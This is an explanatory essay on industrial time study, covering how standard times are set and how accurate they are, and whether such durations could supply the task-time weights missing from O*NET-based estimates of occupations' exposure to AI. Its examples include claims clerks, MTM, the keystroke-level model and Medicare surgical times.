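# Standard times and AI task exposure: what timing the parts of a job can tell forecasters about automation

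## Time study, tasks and AI exposure

Time study is an industrial engineering technique for working out how long a piece of work should take. An analyst divides the work into short parts, times each part over repeated cycles, and turns the readings into a standard time, which is the time a qualified worker should need using a prescribed method. Economists who want to know which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) could change also divide jobs into parts. They judge whether AI could do each part or greatly speed it up, and combine the judgements into a score for the whole occupation. They mostly lack the durations that time study produces. Almost all of them take their lists of tasks from O*NET, a US government database that has ratings of how often workers do each task but no figure for how long it takes.

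### What time study was for

Frederick W. Taylor, an American engineer, first used time study at the Midvale Steel Company in the late nineteenth century, and his concern was pay. In *Shop Management* (1911), he recalls complaining in 1895 that data was what a firm most needed to set piece rates. His remedy was to divide each repeated job into elementary operations and time each one. *Shop Management* describes one job where output had held at ten pieces a day for years under a rate that paid more per piece to workers who met the target. Output fell to between six and eight pieces when the company switched to a flat 25 cents a piece. The switch coincided with a general wage cut, so the pay scheme may not account for the whole drop.

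By the middle of the twentieth century, companies routinely tied pay to standard times. Pigage and Tucker explain in *Motion and Time Study* (1954) that the standard is the minimum rate of production a company expects in return for the base wage, and that output above it earns a bonus. Managers also used the times for planning, because, as Aft points out in *Work Measurement*, managers cannot promise a delivery date or work out how many people to employ until they know the time for every operation.

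Most of this happened in factories, but much of the interest in AI concerns offices. Taylor thought that clerks' work could be timed just as well, and Aft includes clerical work among the kinds that standards cover. It is less clear how many offices have such standards today. According to *Z94.17*, the terminology standard of the Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), use of the techniques is "on a plateau", and firms pay less attention to individual workplaces as they mechanise.

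### O*NET and exposure scores

The US Department of Labor launched O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, in 1998. Future Skills Centre's *A database for a changing economy*, a summary of a review of the system, says its purposes include career guidance, re-employment counselling and workforce development. In O*NET, a task is a statement of something people in an occupation do. O*NET's *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET labels a task "core" if at least 67% of the workers it surveys call the task relevant and their average importance rating is 3 or more out of 5; the rest are "supplemental".

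O*NET's *Task Ratings* describes tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, but not by duration. The frequency scale has seven bands, which O*NET's *Task Categories* lists from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". The lack of durations hardly matters for O*NET's original purposes, such as helping school leavers choose a career, but it matters a good deal for estimating how much of a working week AI could affect.

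AI exposure is the extent to which AI could do a task or greatly speed it up. Researchers score each task, often by asking whether AI would halve the time it takes, and then combine the scores by occupation. A high score indicates what AI could do and is not a forecast of job loss. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) stress in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that wages and employment need not fall in an occupation with a large exposed share, and that AI could not necessarily take over the whole occupation.

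In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) popularised the practice of treating a job as a bundle of tasks. They described work as a series of things a machine might have to do, such as moving an object or performing a calculation. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code. They theorised that cheap computers replace workers in routine tasks and make workers more productive in nonroutine ones. They tested this on US data for 1960 to 1998, taking the task content of jobs from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET. From the 1970s on, workers did less routine work and more analytic and interactive work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. The model explained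 about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so data on job titles alone would not have shown it. The boundary between routine and nonroutine tasks has since moved, and machines now do two of the paper's examples of nonroutine work, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

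### From motions to occupations

Industrial engineers and economists mean different things by "task". Engineers divide work into a pyramid of levels. King Saud University's *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on work systems, lays out these levels with rough durations.

The smallest units of work are basic motions, such as reaching for an object or grasping it. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who developed motion study around the time of Taylor's work, listed seventeen of these motions and called them therbligs, roughly "Gilbreth" spelled backwards. Several motions make up a work element, which takes six seconds or longer. Fastening a component to a base part with nuts and bolts is one example. IISE's *Z94.17* glossary defines an element as a part of the work cycle that is "distinct, describable, and measurable." The analyst needs to see where an element starts and stops in order to time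 it. Elements make up a task, and a repetitive factory task takes from 30 seconds to several minutes.

An O*NET task is usually much larger than an element, and it also differs in kind. O*NET lists 26 tasks for *Insurance Claims and Policy Processing Clerks*. One is to provide customer service, such as telling people how to proceed with a claim or referring them to a repair shop, and it has no definite beginning or end. Another is to calculate the amount of a claim, which has a beginning and an end but involves very different work for a cracked windscreen than for a burnt-out warehouse.

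Another difficulty is that a time study is valid only for the method the analyst observed, as Pigage and Tucker insist, and a new method calls for a new study. The O*NET entry covers some 259,000 people at a great many companies, who cannot all be using the same software and procedures. The O*NET tasks also overlap. The clerks' list has one task for transcribing data and entering it into a computer and another for entering claims information into database systems, and the same few minutes at a keyboard could belong to either. In a time study, the elements follow one another through the cycle and every second falls in one of them, so their times add up to the time for the job, but times for the O*NET tasks may not.

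An observer could time a task instance, which is one occurrence of the task, such as calculating one claim or answering one letter. Task duration is the time a person needs for one instance. When instances vary as much as the clerks' do, any single duration has to be an average over easy and hard cases.

### The basic sum

The time share of a task is the fraction of an occupation's working time that the task takes. It equals the frequency of the task times its duration, divided by the total working time. With time shares in hand, the exposure of an occupation is a weighted average:

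**occupation exposure = sum over all tasks of (time share × exposure score)**

A hypothetical lift technician has only three tasks in a 40-hour week. In this example, AI cannot help with repairs (score 0), can fully help with reports (score 1) and can partly help with ordering parts (score 0.5).

| Task | Times a week | Hours each time | Hours a week | Time share | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
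| Repair a lift | 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Write a service report | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Order parts | 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the exposure of the job is (0 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.50. With time shares as weights, the same scores give (0.75 × 0) + (0.125 × 1) + (0.125 × 0.5) = 0.19. Frequency is the only component of the time share that O*NET contains, but weighting each task by how often the technician does it gives 0.50 again, because parts orders are frequent and quick.

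Equal weights can also understate exposure. If AI could do the repairs but neither desk task, equal weights would give 0.33 and time shares 0.75. If all three tasks had the same score, the weights would make no difference. Weighting matters to the extent that the exposed tasks take more or less time, on average, than the others.

Real occupations show the same effect. The best-known exposure measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives core tasks a weight of 1 and supplemental tasks a weight of 0.5, regardless of how long they take. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that, with these weights, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed, including drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. They estimate that these tasks fill only 16% of a therapist's working time. For claims clerks, weighting by time lowers the exposure score less, from 0.800 to 0.679.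 The time shares are estimates based partly on a language model's judgement of which tasks take longer, because no public dataset has the durations. The American Time Use Survey, in which Americans report how they spend their day, is too coarse to separate one work task from another.

Other researchers have weighted tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, which are a doubtful stand-in for time. Barbers rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but they very likely spend far more of the day cutting hair.

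### Three uses of time

In the basic sum, time is a **weight**, the share of the job that a task fills. Forecasters also use time in two other ways, and the three uses are easy to confuse because all are measured in hours and minutes.

Time can be an **outcome**, the amount that AI saves. Suppose the lift technician starts dictating reports to an AI system and each one takes 10 minutes instead of 30. At ten reports a week, this saves 200 minutes, or about 8% of the working week. The table above doesn't show this saving. Measuring it requires timing the same work done with AI and checking that the reports are as good as before. An exposure score often includes a guess about this saving, since the person scoring the task may have to decide whether AI would halve the time. So time can enter the basic sum twice, as the weight and as part of the score.

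Time can also be a **predictor**, since tasks that take people longer may be harder for AI. Researchers who test AI systems summarise their results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. This measure uses the time a single instance of a task takes, regardless of how much of anyone's week the task fills. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, distinguish the time an author takes to write one chapter from the share of the week the author spends writing.

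A number that is useful for one of these purposes may be useless for another. The technician's reports and parts orders each take up one-eighth of the week, so they carry equal weight, but they are not interchangeable as predictors because one report takes twice as long as one order. Similarly, an annual audit that takes an accountant 80 hours fills less than 4% of a 2,080-hour working year, so it barely changes the job's exposure. Yet it is a far more demanding test of whether AI can complete a long piece of work than a thousand five-minute invoices, which fill slightly more of the year. Neither the 80 hours nor the 4% indicates how much time AI would save on the audit.

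### What standard times might supply

Standard times seem an obvious source for the task-level inputs missing from O*NET. They are durations, engineers have been setting them for a century, and companies already use them to pay and schedule people. The open questions are whether they can supply those inputs and what forecasters still wouldn't know if they did.

Standard times might help forecasters estimate the weights. A company that knew the standard time for each kind of claim, and how many of each kind its clerks handled, could multiply the two to get hours per task. It would first have to decide which elements belong to which O*NET statement, which is a matter of judgement because the statements overlap. A standard time is also the time the work should take, whereas a time share divides up the time it does take. The King Saud University slides list some causes of the difference, such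 as waiting for work, interruptions, poor layout and unnecessary steps. The shares will still be right if this lost time is spread proportionally across the tasks, but if it is concentrated in one task, standard times will understate that task's weight.

The case for the other two uses is weaker. A standard time describes a person working by the present method, so it can provide the "before" in a comparison with AI but not the "after". As a predictor, it gives the duration of one instance of a task, but engineers have mostly timed short, repeated work. It is also an open question whether duration is what makes work hard for AI. Even with a complete set of durations, forecasters would need other means to determine the exposure scores, whether employers would adopt the AI, and what they would do with the hours it freed.

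## How a standard time is set

A company might set a standard time of 4.93 minutes for processing one simple insurance claim. An analyst reaches such a figure by fixing the method, dividing the job into elements, timing them over many claims, adjusting for the clerk's pace and adding an allowance for rest and interruptions. Only the timings come from a stopwatch, and the other inputs are choices and judgements.

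### Fixing the method

The analyst starts by writing down how the worker should do the job. According to King Saud University's *Introduction to Work Measurement* (2017), this description should cover the worker's motions, tools and equipment, the workplace layout, the working conditions, the setup, and any irregular elements that do not occur in every cycle. For a claims clerk, it would name the software, the order of the screens, and the documents to check.

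Three things affect how long a job takes. Almström (2024), in *Time Data Management*, a handbook for manufacturers, calls them method (how the worker does the job), performance (how fast the worker does it) and utilisation (how much of the time goes on work rather than on waiting and disturbances). The method has to be fixed first, because otherwise an analyst who sees one claim take twice as long as another cannot tell which of the three caused the difference. Almström considers it pointless to set a time for work that nobody has standardised.

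### Choosing the elements

The analyst separates the elements with breakpoints, which IISE defines as points in the cycle that an observer can easily recognize by sight or sound. *EIT Industrial Review, Second Edition* counts any time outside the elements as allowance. O'Reilly's *Time Study Method* advises against elements shorter than three seconds, which are hard to time.

In office work, a new window or a press of the Enter key makes a good breakpoint. The analyst has to put reading and deciding in the same element because nothing visible or audible marks the moment when a clerk stops reading and starts deciding.

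Analysts also have rules about what to keep apart. Almström separates activities that happen at different frequencies, such as once per item and once per batch, and starts a new element wherever something different begins to determine the time. Constant elements take about the same time in every cycle, while variable elements depend on some feature of the case. A hypothetical simple claim could break down like this:

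| Element | Type | Ends when the clerk | Observed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and read the claim | Constant | opens the policy record | 0.80 |
| Check that the policy covers the loss | Constant | opens the invoice | 1.10 |
| Enter three invoice lines, 0.30 each | Variable | saves the last line | 0.90 |
| Calculate the payment | Constant | saves the amount | 0.70 |
| Approve the claim and close the file | Constant | closes the file | 0.50 |
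| **Total** | | | **4.00** |

A claim with ten invoice lines has seven more lines to enter than a claim with three, which adds 2.10 minutes. The analyst can work this out without another study. Timing the data entry and the calculation together would have given an average over whatever invoices came in that day.

Sometimes the clerk has to telephone a customer about a missing invoice. The analyst records the call separately, as an irregular element, so that it does not inflate the time recorded for the element it interrupted.

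### Timing the cycles

The analyst times an experienced worker over repeated cycles, discards cycles with disturbances or departures from the method, and averages the rest. Almström gives ten cycles as a rule of thumb. For most assembly jobs, the US Department of Labor considers 20 to 25 minutes of timing long enough.

How many cycles the analyst really needs depends on how much the times vary. The usual formula is:

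**n = (z × CV ÷ e)²**

The number of cycles to time is n = (z × CV ÷ e)², where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean), and e is the acceptable error as a fraction of the mean. The analyst estimates CV from a short pilot. With a CV of 0.2 and an acceptable error of 5%, n is (1.96 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05)² = 61.5, so the analyst needs about 62 cycles. Ten cycles would leave an error of about 12%.

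Timing 62 four-minute claims takes a little over four hours. If the claims are more varied and CV is 0.5, the analyst needs 385 of them, or nearly 26 hours of observation. Restricting the study to one kind of claim may be more practical. Extra cycles reduce only the error from chance variation between cycles. They do not correct a mistaken performance rating or any errors from adding up separately timed elements.

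### Rating the pace

The clerk in the study may work faster or slower than normal, so the analyst applies a performance rating, with 100% as the normal pace:

**normal time = observed time × performance rating**

If the analyst rates the clerk at 110%, the normal time is 4.00 × 1.10 = 4.40 minutes. The figure goes up because someone working at a normal pace would take longer than this clerk did.

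Almström thinks it is best to calculate the rating by dividing an existing standard time for the cycle by the measured time. This works only if the company already has a standard from another method. Otherwise the analyst has to judge the pace by eye, which takes training and experience.

A standard time also depends on what pace counts as normal. A common reference is Methods-Time Measurement (MTM), a system of standard times for basic motions. Its normal pace, which comes from studies of American industrial workers in the 1940s, is one that a person of average physical ability can keep up without exhaustion or injury. Almström accepts that people may question whether this pace suits every part of the world today, but points out that human physiology has hardly changed in 80 years. That argument is reasonable for lifting and reaching, but it doesn't help much with the claims clerk, whose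 speed at checking a policy has little to do with physical ability.

### Adding allowances

Nobody can work at the normal pace for every minute of a shift, so the last step is to add an allowance:

**standard time = normal time × (1 + allowance)**

A 12% allowance raises the claim's normal time of 4.40 minutes to a standard time of 4.40 × 1.12 = 4.93 minutes. According to IISE, allowances usually cover personal needs, rest, minor unavoidable delays and irregular elements. The telephone call about a missing invoice is an irregular element. If it takes 4.4 minutes at a normal pace and happens once in 50 claims, it adds 0.088 minutes per claim, or 2% of the normal time. The rest of the allowance, 10% of the normal time, would cover rest, personal needs and delays. Almström reports that companies and workers typically agree on about five minutes an hour for personal time and recovery.

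A percentage allowance can be a share of the normal time or a share of the working day. The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #39D* (2008), on piece rates for workers with disabilities who earn less than the minimum wage, requires an allowance of at least 15% of each hour, or nine minutes. Some employers multiply the time per unit by 1.15 and believe they have complied, but this gives less than eight minutes an hour. The correct factor is 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.176. In the claims example, 12% of the normal time gives the clerk 51 minutes in an eight-hour day. If the company had meant 12% of the day, the clerk would get 58 minutes and the standard time would be 5.00 minutes.

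The same stopwatch readings can also produce different standards because methods differ in which allowances they set as percentages. In *Personal, Unavoidable Delay, and Fatigue Allowances for Setting Performance Standards*, Das (1990) argues for giving personal time and delays a fixed number of minutes per day, because they do not depend on how fast someone works, and for applying a percentage only to fatigue from manual work. He compared his method with two others and calculated that it would save a company substantial labour costs.

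Almström prefers to leave the allowance factor out of planning times because it hides waiting and disturbances that the company ought to measure and reduce. A company that followed this advice would record 4.40 minutes for the claim, while one that included the allowance would record 4.93, and both might call the figure a standard time. Anyone who collects standard times from several companies needs to find out what each has included.

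### Work sampling and standard data

The procedure so far descends from Taylor's, and it is slow. Companies have several alternatives, but not all of them produce a standard time.

In **work sampling**, an observer looks at workers at many separate moments and records what each is doing. If clerks are on the telephone in 15% of the observations, the estimate is that they spend 15% of their time on the telephone. The number of observations needed is:

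**n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ f²**

Here p is the expected share of time and f is the acceptable error in that share. For an activity that takes 10% of the time, Almström calculates that an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 3,458 observations. With 30 clerks, an observer would have to look at each one about 23 times a day for a week. The same error would make the result useless for an activity that takes 1% of the time.

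Almström recommends the technique for administrative work as well as for factories. An early application, *A Work Sampling Investigation of White Collar Workers (Female-Clerical)*, covered 30 clerical workers in four departments. Its aims were to find out how the workers divided their effort among activities and to compare the time they spent on personal needs with the allowances recommended in textbooks.

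Work sampling is a natural way to estimate the claims clerk's time shares, but it does not give durations. To get a duration, the analyst also needs to count how many times the activity occurs. A clerk who spends 15% of an eight-hour day on the telephone and makes 12 calls averages six minutes a call. This is how long calls take now, uncorrected for pace or method, so it is not a standard time.

**Standard data are** times that a company has established and can reuse. The analyst stores each element with a constant time or a formula. For the claim above, the normal time in minutes is 3.41 + 0.33 × the number of invoice lines, which gives 4.40 for three lines and 6.71 for ten. A company can estimate the time for a new product by combining stored elements, without new observations. Almström describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which an inexperienced user of such a system set the time for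 a new product on an existing line. The user needed a quarter of the time that an experienced analyst needed with the company's usual method.

The truck maker Scania replaced predetermined times with stopwatches and video in the 2000s, but every new model or variant then required more filming and another study. In 2016 it introduced a system of standard data that its engineers had built from predetermined times. Almström calls the system a great success and reports that staff no longer dispute the times. Scania was a partner in the project that produced the handbook, so this assessment is not independent.

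### Predetermined motion times

Taylor timed the elements of a job, and the Gilbreths studied the motions within them. A predetermined motion time system combines the two approaches by assigning a time to each basic motion. The analyst lists the motions in a job, looks up their times in a table and adds them together. The analyst can therefore set a time for a job that nobody has done yet, and doesn't need to rate anyone's pace because the times in the table are already for a normal pace.

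MTM, the basis of most systems in use today, measures time in units of 0.036 seconds, or one hundred-thousandth of an hour. The time for a motion depends on distance, force and precision. When a worker makes two motions at once, only the longer one counts. The original version is very detailed and slow to apply, and engineers have developed several simpler ones. SAM, the version most used in Sweden, describes handling an object as "get" and "put" over distances of 10, 45 or 80 centimetres. It gives 15 units, or 0.54 seconds, for a step. A certified analyst still needs about 25 minutes to analyse one minute of work.

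Two other well-known systems, MOST and MODAPTS, also give up some detail for speed. MOST, the Maynard Operation Sequence Technique, codes work in standard sequences of motions (Vedanthi, 2025, *Integrating MODAPTS and Artificial Intelligence for Data-Driven Work Measurement and Methods Improvement*). MODAPTS, which dates from the 1960s, assigns units of time to movements of body parts and is easier to learn than MTM.

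For short manual jobs, the predictions can be quite accurate. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) used MTM to set a human benchmark for industrial assembly robots. They checked the predictions against skilled workers, who repeated each assembly five times. The average times were between 8% shorter and 4% longer than predicted. The test covered only trained people doing fixed sequences of movements, such as putting together a small electrical module in about 20 seconds.

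### The keystroke-level model

Office workers make motions too, mostly with a keyboard and mouse. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed a way to predict how long an expert user takes to do a given task on a given computer system. The analyst lists the low-level operations and adds up their times. DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* gives these values:

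| Operation | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Press a key or mouse button | 0.2 |
| Point at something with the mouse | 1.1 |
| Move a hand between keyboard and mouse | 0.4 |
| Prepare mentally for the next step | 1.35 |
| Wait for the computer | Depends on the system |

Suppose a clerk enters a six-digit payment. The clerk moves a hand to the mouse (0.4 seconds), prepares mentally (1.35), points at the right field (1.1), clicks (0.2), moves the hand back (0.4), then types six digits and presses Enter (7 × 0.2 = 1.4). The total is 4.85 seconds if the computer responds instantly. The typing time depends on the clerk's skill. The University of Auckland's *Physical and device models* gives 0.12 seconds per key for a good typist and 1.20 for someone who cannot type.

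In the model, each act of mental preparation takes 1.35 seconds, whether the clerk is recalling which field comes next or considering whether a burst pipe was an accident or the result of neglect. The analyst decides where these pauses occur, using rules from Card and colleagues, and a second pause in the example would raise the total by 28%. The University of Auckland distinguishes between working out what to do and doing it, and the model was only meant to cover the second. It could predict the time for entering invoice lines fairly well, but not the time for checking whether the policy covers the loss.

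### Automating the analysis

Video has made work easier to record but not much quicker to analyse. In forestry, where researchers have long timed logging machines, analysts often need at least three times the length of a video to divide it into elements, according to *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Forest Machine Operations Using 3D Video Classification* (2025). Wielgosz, Berg and colleagues, who wrote the paper, trained a neural network to divide the video automatically, using about two hours of dashcam footage of a harvester.

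The network distinguished four work elements, such as driving and cutting, with an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. But the network labelled clips that people had already cut from the footage, so the study did not test whether it could find where an element starts and stops. Wielgosz and colleagues also left out two categories with too few examples. One was time when the machine stood still, which an analyst would need to set an allowance for delays.

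In *IMPACT*, Wen, Zaremski and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which models had to find the boundaries themselves. They filmed 13 people assembling and dismantling angle grinders and had experts label the steps. The highest-scoring model reached an F1 of 71.5 out of 100 when the same people appeared in the training and test videos. Its score fell to 42.7 for people it had not seen before, and to 15.9 for a different model of grinder. Another model scored between 37 and 41 in all three conditions. Results were worse for individual hand movements, which are closer to what MTM needs. The first model scored 58 for the left hand and 67 for the right with familiar people, and below 8 for both with new ones.

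Even these scores overstate how useful the models would be for time study. A step counts as correct if the model's segment and the experts' segment overlap by at least half of the total time they span. A model could therefore time a ten-second step at five seconds, or at twenty, and still be marked correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, was on average 19 seconds late in recognising that a step was complete. All the models almost completely failed to recognise when a worker was recovering from a mistake, and an analyst has to identify these episodes to exclude them.

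Training a model on labelled examples of each job takes considerable work. *ConsensusTAS* (2026) presents a method that divides construction videos into phases without labels. In preliminary results, the method split a bricklayer's work into nine plausible phases, which the researchers then described. Two of the phases lasted only 1.1 seconds, well below the three-second minimum for a stopwatch study. Software can time such short phases, but someone still has to decide whether they are meaningful parts of the job.

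Screen recordings avoid the problem of hands and tools blocking the camera's view. In *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), a vision-language model extracted users' actions from recordings of 10 to 50 minutes in 1.4 to 6.2 minutes each, far faster than a human analyst. But the model processed only one frame every five seconds, which is too coarse to time the shorter elements of a clerk's work.

Vedanthi says software can generate 40% to 70% of standard elements from video, but gives no source for the range. He says it can fail when the view is obstructed, the use of tools is ambiguous or several workers are in one scene, and warns that a model trained in one plant may not work in another. He proposes that software suggest MODAPTS codes and an engineer review the uncertain ones. This would remove the need for a performance rating, because the times would come from the MODAPTS table, but the engineer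 would still have to settle the method and the allowances.

### When a standard is valid

A valid standard time requires one prescribed method and a worker trained in it. McGraw Hill's textbook definition also requires specified tools, materials and workplace arrangements. Workers find shortcuts as they gain experience, so a company has to check regularly that they still use the method it timed.

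The work also has to be repetitive. IRIMEE, a training institute of Indian Railways, requires work to have countable units, a reasonably consistent way of doing them and enough volume to justify the study. Counting units is useful only if someone can check that each one is complete and correct. A clerk who skips the coverage check will close claims faster, but has not done the job the standard describes.

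Assembly lines meet these conditions well. Almström notes that it is mainly manufacturers with assembly lines that have kept good time standards, because they need the times to divide work evenly between stations. Packing, data entry and simple claims can also meet the conditions. Craft work, rare jobs and work that people may do in their own way generally do not meet them.

When work varies predictably, an analyst can group similar jobs and set a standard time for each group. For cable harnesses, for example, the analyst can time the assembly of many harnesses, group them by number of contacts, and use the average time for each group. An insurer could group claims by number of invoice lines in the same way. This method fails when the time depends on something the clerk discovers while processing the claim, such as signs of fraud.

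Among the O*NET tasks for claims clerks, entering claims information into a database suits a standard time well. Calculating the amount of a claim suits one only for simple, similar claims, and customer service hardly suits one at all.

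## How accurate standard times are

The standard time of 4.93 minutes for a simple claim may be less accurate than its two decimal places imply, because it depends on a judgment of the clerk's pace, a sum of separately timed elements, an allowance, and a method that the company may since have changed. An error in any of these affects estimates of time shares mainly if it differs from task to task. If all of an insurer's standard times are 20% too long, the insurer will employ too many clerks, but its estimate of the fraction of the week each task takes will still be right.

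### Errors in performance rating

An error in the performance rating changes the standard by the same proportion. In the claims example, the analyst rated the clerk at 110% of normal pace. A second analyst who judged the same clerk's pace to be normal would have set a standard of 4.48 minutes instead of 4.93.

Timing more claims would not show which analyst was right. With 62 cycles, the error from chance variation is about 5%. If ratings are typically wrong by 10% and the two errors are independent, the combined error is about 11% (the square root of 5² + 10²). Timing four times as many claims would halve the error from chance variation but reduce the combined error only to 10.3%.

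Some analysts consistently rate workers too generously or too strictly. Others keep their ratings too close to 100%, which underrates fast workers and overrates slow ones. Suppose the true normal time for a claim is 4.40 minutes. A clerk working at 120% of normal pace takes 3.67 minutes, and an analyst who rates this clerk at 110% gets a normal time of 4.03 minutes. A clerk working at 80% takes 5.50 minutes, and a rating of 90% gives 4.95 minutes. The normal time for the same job therefore differs by 23% depending on which clerk the analyst timed. Timing several clerks helps if some are fast and others slow.

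Experts can be good at judging which jobs take longer without being good at judging pace. *Validity of Expert Judgments of Performance Time* (1970) compared estimates from eight judges with measured times on five tasks. The median estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the median measured times. The correlation would have been the same if the judges had doubled every estimate, so it does not rule out a uniform bias. The judges' estimates of the longest time anyone would take were close to the slowest times measured. Their estimates of the shortest time were too high, which suggests that they had a poorer idea of how fast people can work. The judges estimated durations rather than rating a worker's pace, so the study is only indirect evidence about performance rating.

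An error in the rating does not affect time shares if the analyst uses one rating for a whole study, because every element is multiplied by the same number. If the analyst rates each element separately, the errors can differ between elements and distort the shares. This is a particular risk in office work, where an observer can see how fast a clerk types but not how fast the clerk thinks. Errors can also differ between tasks when different analysts have timed them.

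### Adding up the elements

When an analyst times all the elements in the same cycles, their average times add up to the average cycle time, even if clerks who read slowly also type slowly. When the analyst instead uses an element's time from another job, as with standard data, or builds up a job from a table of motions, the total is right only if each element takes the same time on average whatever comes before and after it.

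The time an activity takes often depends on the activity before it, so adding standard times can give the wrong total. Almström gives the example of setting up a machine to make a different product. Changing from product A to product B may take longer than changing back, because the first change requires calibrating a fixture and the second only requires removing it. A company that stores a single setup time for the machine will get the total wrong whenever the order of production changes. Adding times also gives the wrong total when activities overlap, as when a telephone operator types while the customer is talking.

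Users of predetermined times reply that the tables already allow for some of this. The original version of MTM, for example, has shorter times for reaching when the hand is already moving. They also argue that small errors tend to cancel over a long job. If a job has 20 motions of equal length, and the time for each is wrong by 10% in a random direction, the total will typically be wrong by only about 2%. But if all the errors go in the same direction, the total is wrong by 10%.

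Voigt and Haddadin's assembly tests suggest that total times can be accurate enough for short manual jobs. They are weaker evidence about the separate motions, because an overestimate for grasping could offset an underestimate for positioning. A forecaster who wants to know each motion's share of the total time needs the separate times to be accurate too.

### Pay and outdated standards

When a standard time determines pay, workers gain from a longer one and their employer gains from a shorter one. With a standard time of 4.93 minutes, a clerk has to process about 97 claims in an eight-hour day to earn the base wage. If the standard were 10% longer, 89 would be enough, and a clerk who processed 97 would earn a bonus of about 10% for the same work. A clerk therefore has a reason to work slowly while the analyst is watching, and the company has a reason to want a strict rating.

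Workers also have a reason to hold back after the study, because a manager who sees everyone beating the standard may tighten it. Taylor complained about workers holding back, which he called soldiering. In the Hawthorne studies of the 1920s and 1930s, researchers observed a group of workers wiring telephone equipment at a Western Electric factory near Chicago and concluded that the group had informal ways of keeping output down. Past output from such a group would be a poor guide to how long the work needs to take.

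Yet Almström believes that piece rates kept standards accurate. Fifty years ago, he writes, manufacturers had high-quality time standards because workers would otherwise have received the wrong pay. Most companies moved to fixed monthly salaries in the 1970s and 1980s and lost much of their motivation to keep the times up to date. Tying pay to a standard gives one side a reason to distort it, but also gives the other side a reason to check it. Once pay no longer depends on the standard, errors may matter too little for anyone to correct them.

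Almström reports that companies commonly never adjust a time once it is in their planning system. For example, a company may buy a robot that greatly shortens a job without anyone telling the department that keeps the times. Almström describes the gap between stored and actual times as "substantial and very variable", though many managers believe it is small and constant. A small, constant gap would do little harm to time shares.

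Outdated times are unlikely to be wrong by a constant percentage. In the claims example, the normal time was 3.41 minutes plus 0.33 minutes per invoice line. If new software fills in most of each line, cutting the time per line to 0.11 minutes, and nobody updates the standard, the normal time will be too high by 0.22 minutes per line, and the percentage error will grow with the number of lines.

| | Stored normal time | Actual normal time | Error in stored time |
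|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with 3 lines | 4.40 | 3.74 | 18% too long |
| Claim with 10 lines | 6.71 | 4.51 | 49% too long |

Data entry makes up 49% of the work on a ten-line claim according to the stored times, but its actual share is now 24%. New software usually changes some tasks but not others, so the stored shares become inaccurate as well as the stored total.

Updating the standard immediately can produce the opposite error. Almström notes that workers often perform worse just after a method is improved, because they are still learning and new kinds of disturbance occur. Actual times will then be longer than the new standard for a while.

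Applying one constant allowance factor to all of a company's times can hide errors of the same kind. Almström accepts that this may make plans add up over a long period, but he thinks machines and products probably vary so much that the times mean little on any given day. A constant factor also can't correct the tasks' shares of total time when most of the delays occur in one task.

### Physicians' times in Medicare

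American physicians are among the few professionals whose work has official times. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has paid them under a national fee schedule since 1992. The schedule assigns each service relative value units for the physician's work, the costs of running a practice, and malpractice insurance, and a conversion factor turns the units into dollars. The work component made up about 48% of payments in the early 2010s, when MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, published a contractor's report on physicians' hours.

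The time a service typically takes is one of the main inputs to its work value. These official times come largely from physicians' estimates in surveys. They are not standard times in the engineer's sense, since nobody prescribes a method or rates the surgeon's pace, but they are useful here because researchers have checked them against records.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is legally responsible for the work values, but it largely delegates updating them to a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA), according to *Accuracy of surgical procedure valuations in Medicare's Fee Schedule* (Mathias, 2019). The committee's members come from the major specialty societies and other professional bodies. CMS accepted almost 90% of the committee's recommendations between 1994 and 2010, according to NIHCM, a health policy foundation. The physicians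 who answer the surveys belong to the profession whose pay depends on the answers.

Surgery is a good test of standard times because hospitals record when operations start and finish. *Validation of physician survey estimates of surgical time using operating room logs* (McCall, Cromwell and Braun, 2006) found that surveyed times had become systematically longer than those in the original Harvard study, more than a decade earlier. MedPAC's *Improving the Accuracy of Time in the Medicare Physician Fee Schedule* reported that some times from specialty societies' surveys were considerably higher than times from other sources, such as operating room logs.

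The gap has persisted. In *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons*, Reid, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the official times with operating times recorded directly by a national programme and with estimates based on the anaesthesia time billed to Medicare. These two independent sources generally agreed with each other, but many official times differed substantially from them, and the official times were too long on average. Reid and colleagues recommend that CMS consider moving from surveys to recorded times.

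Several things could explain why the official times are too long. Surgeons may exaggerate because longer times mean higher pay, or they may remember difficult operations better than easy ones. Operations may also have become faster since the survey, but that does not explain McCall and colleagues' comparison with the Harvard study, because faster operations should have made the later survey answers shorter. The comparison does not prove that surgeons exaggerate either, since they may have been treating more difficult cases.

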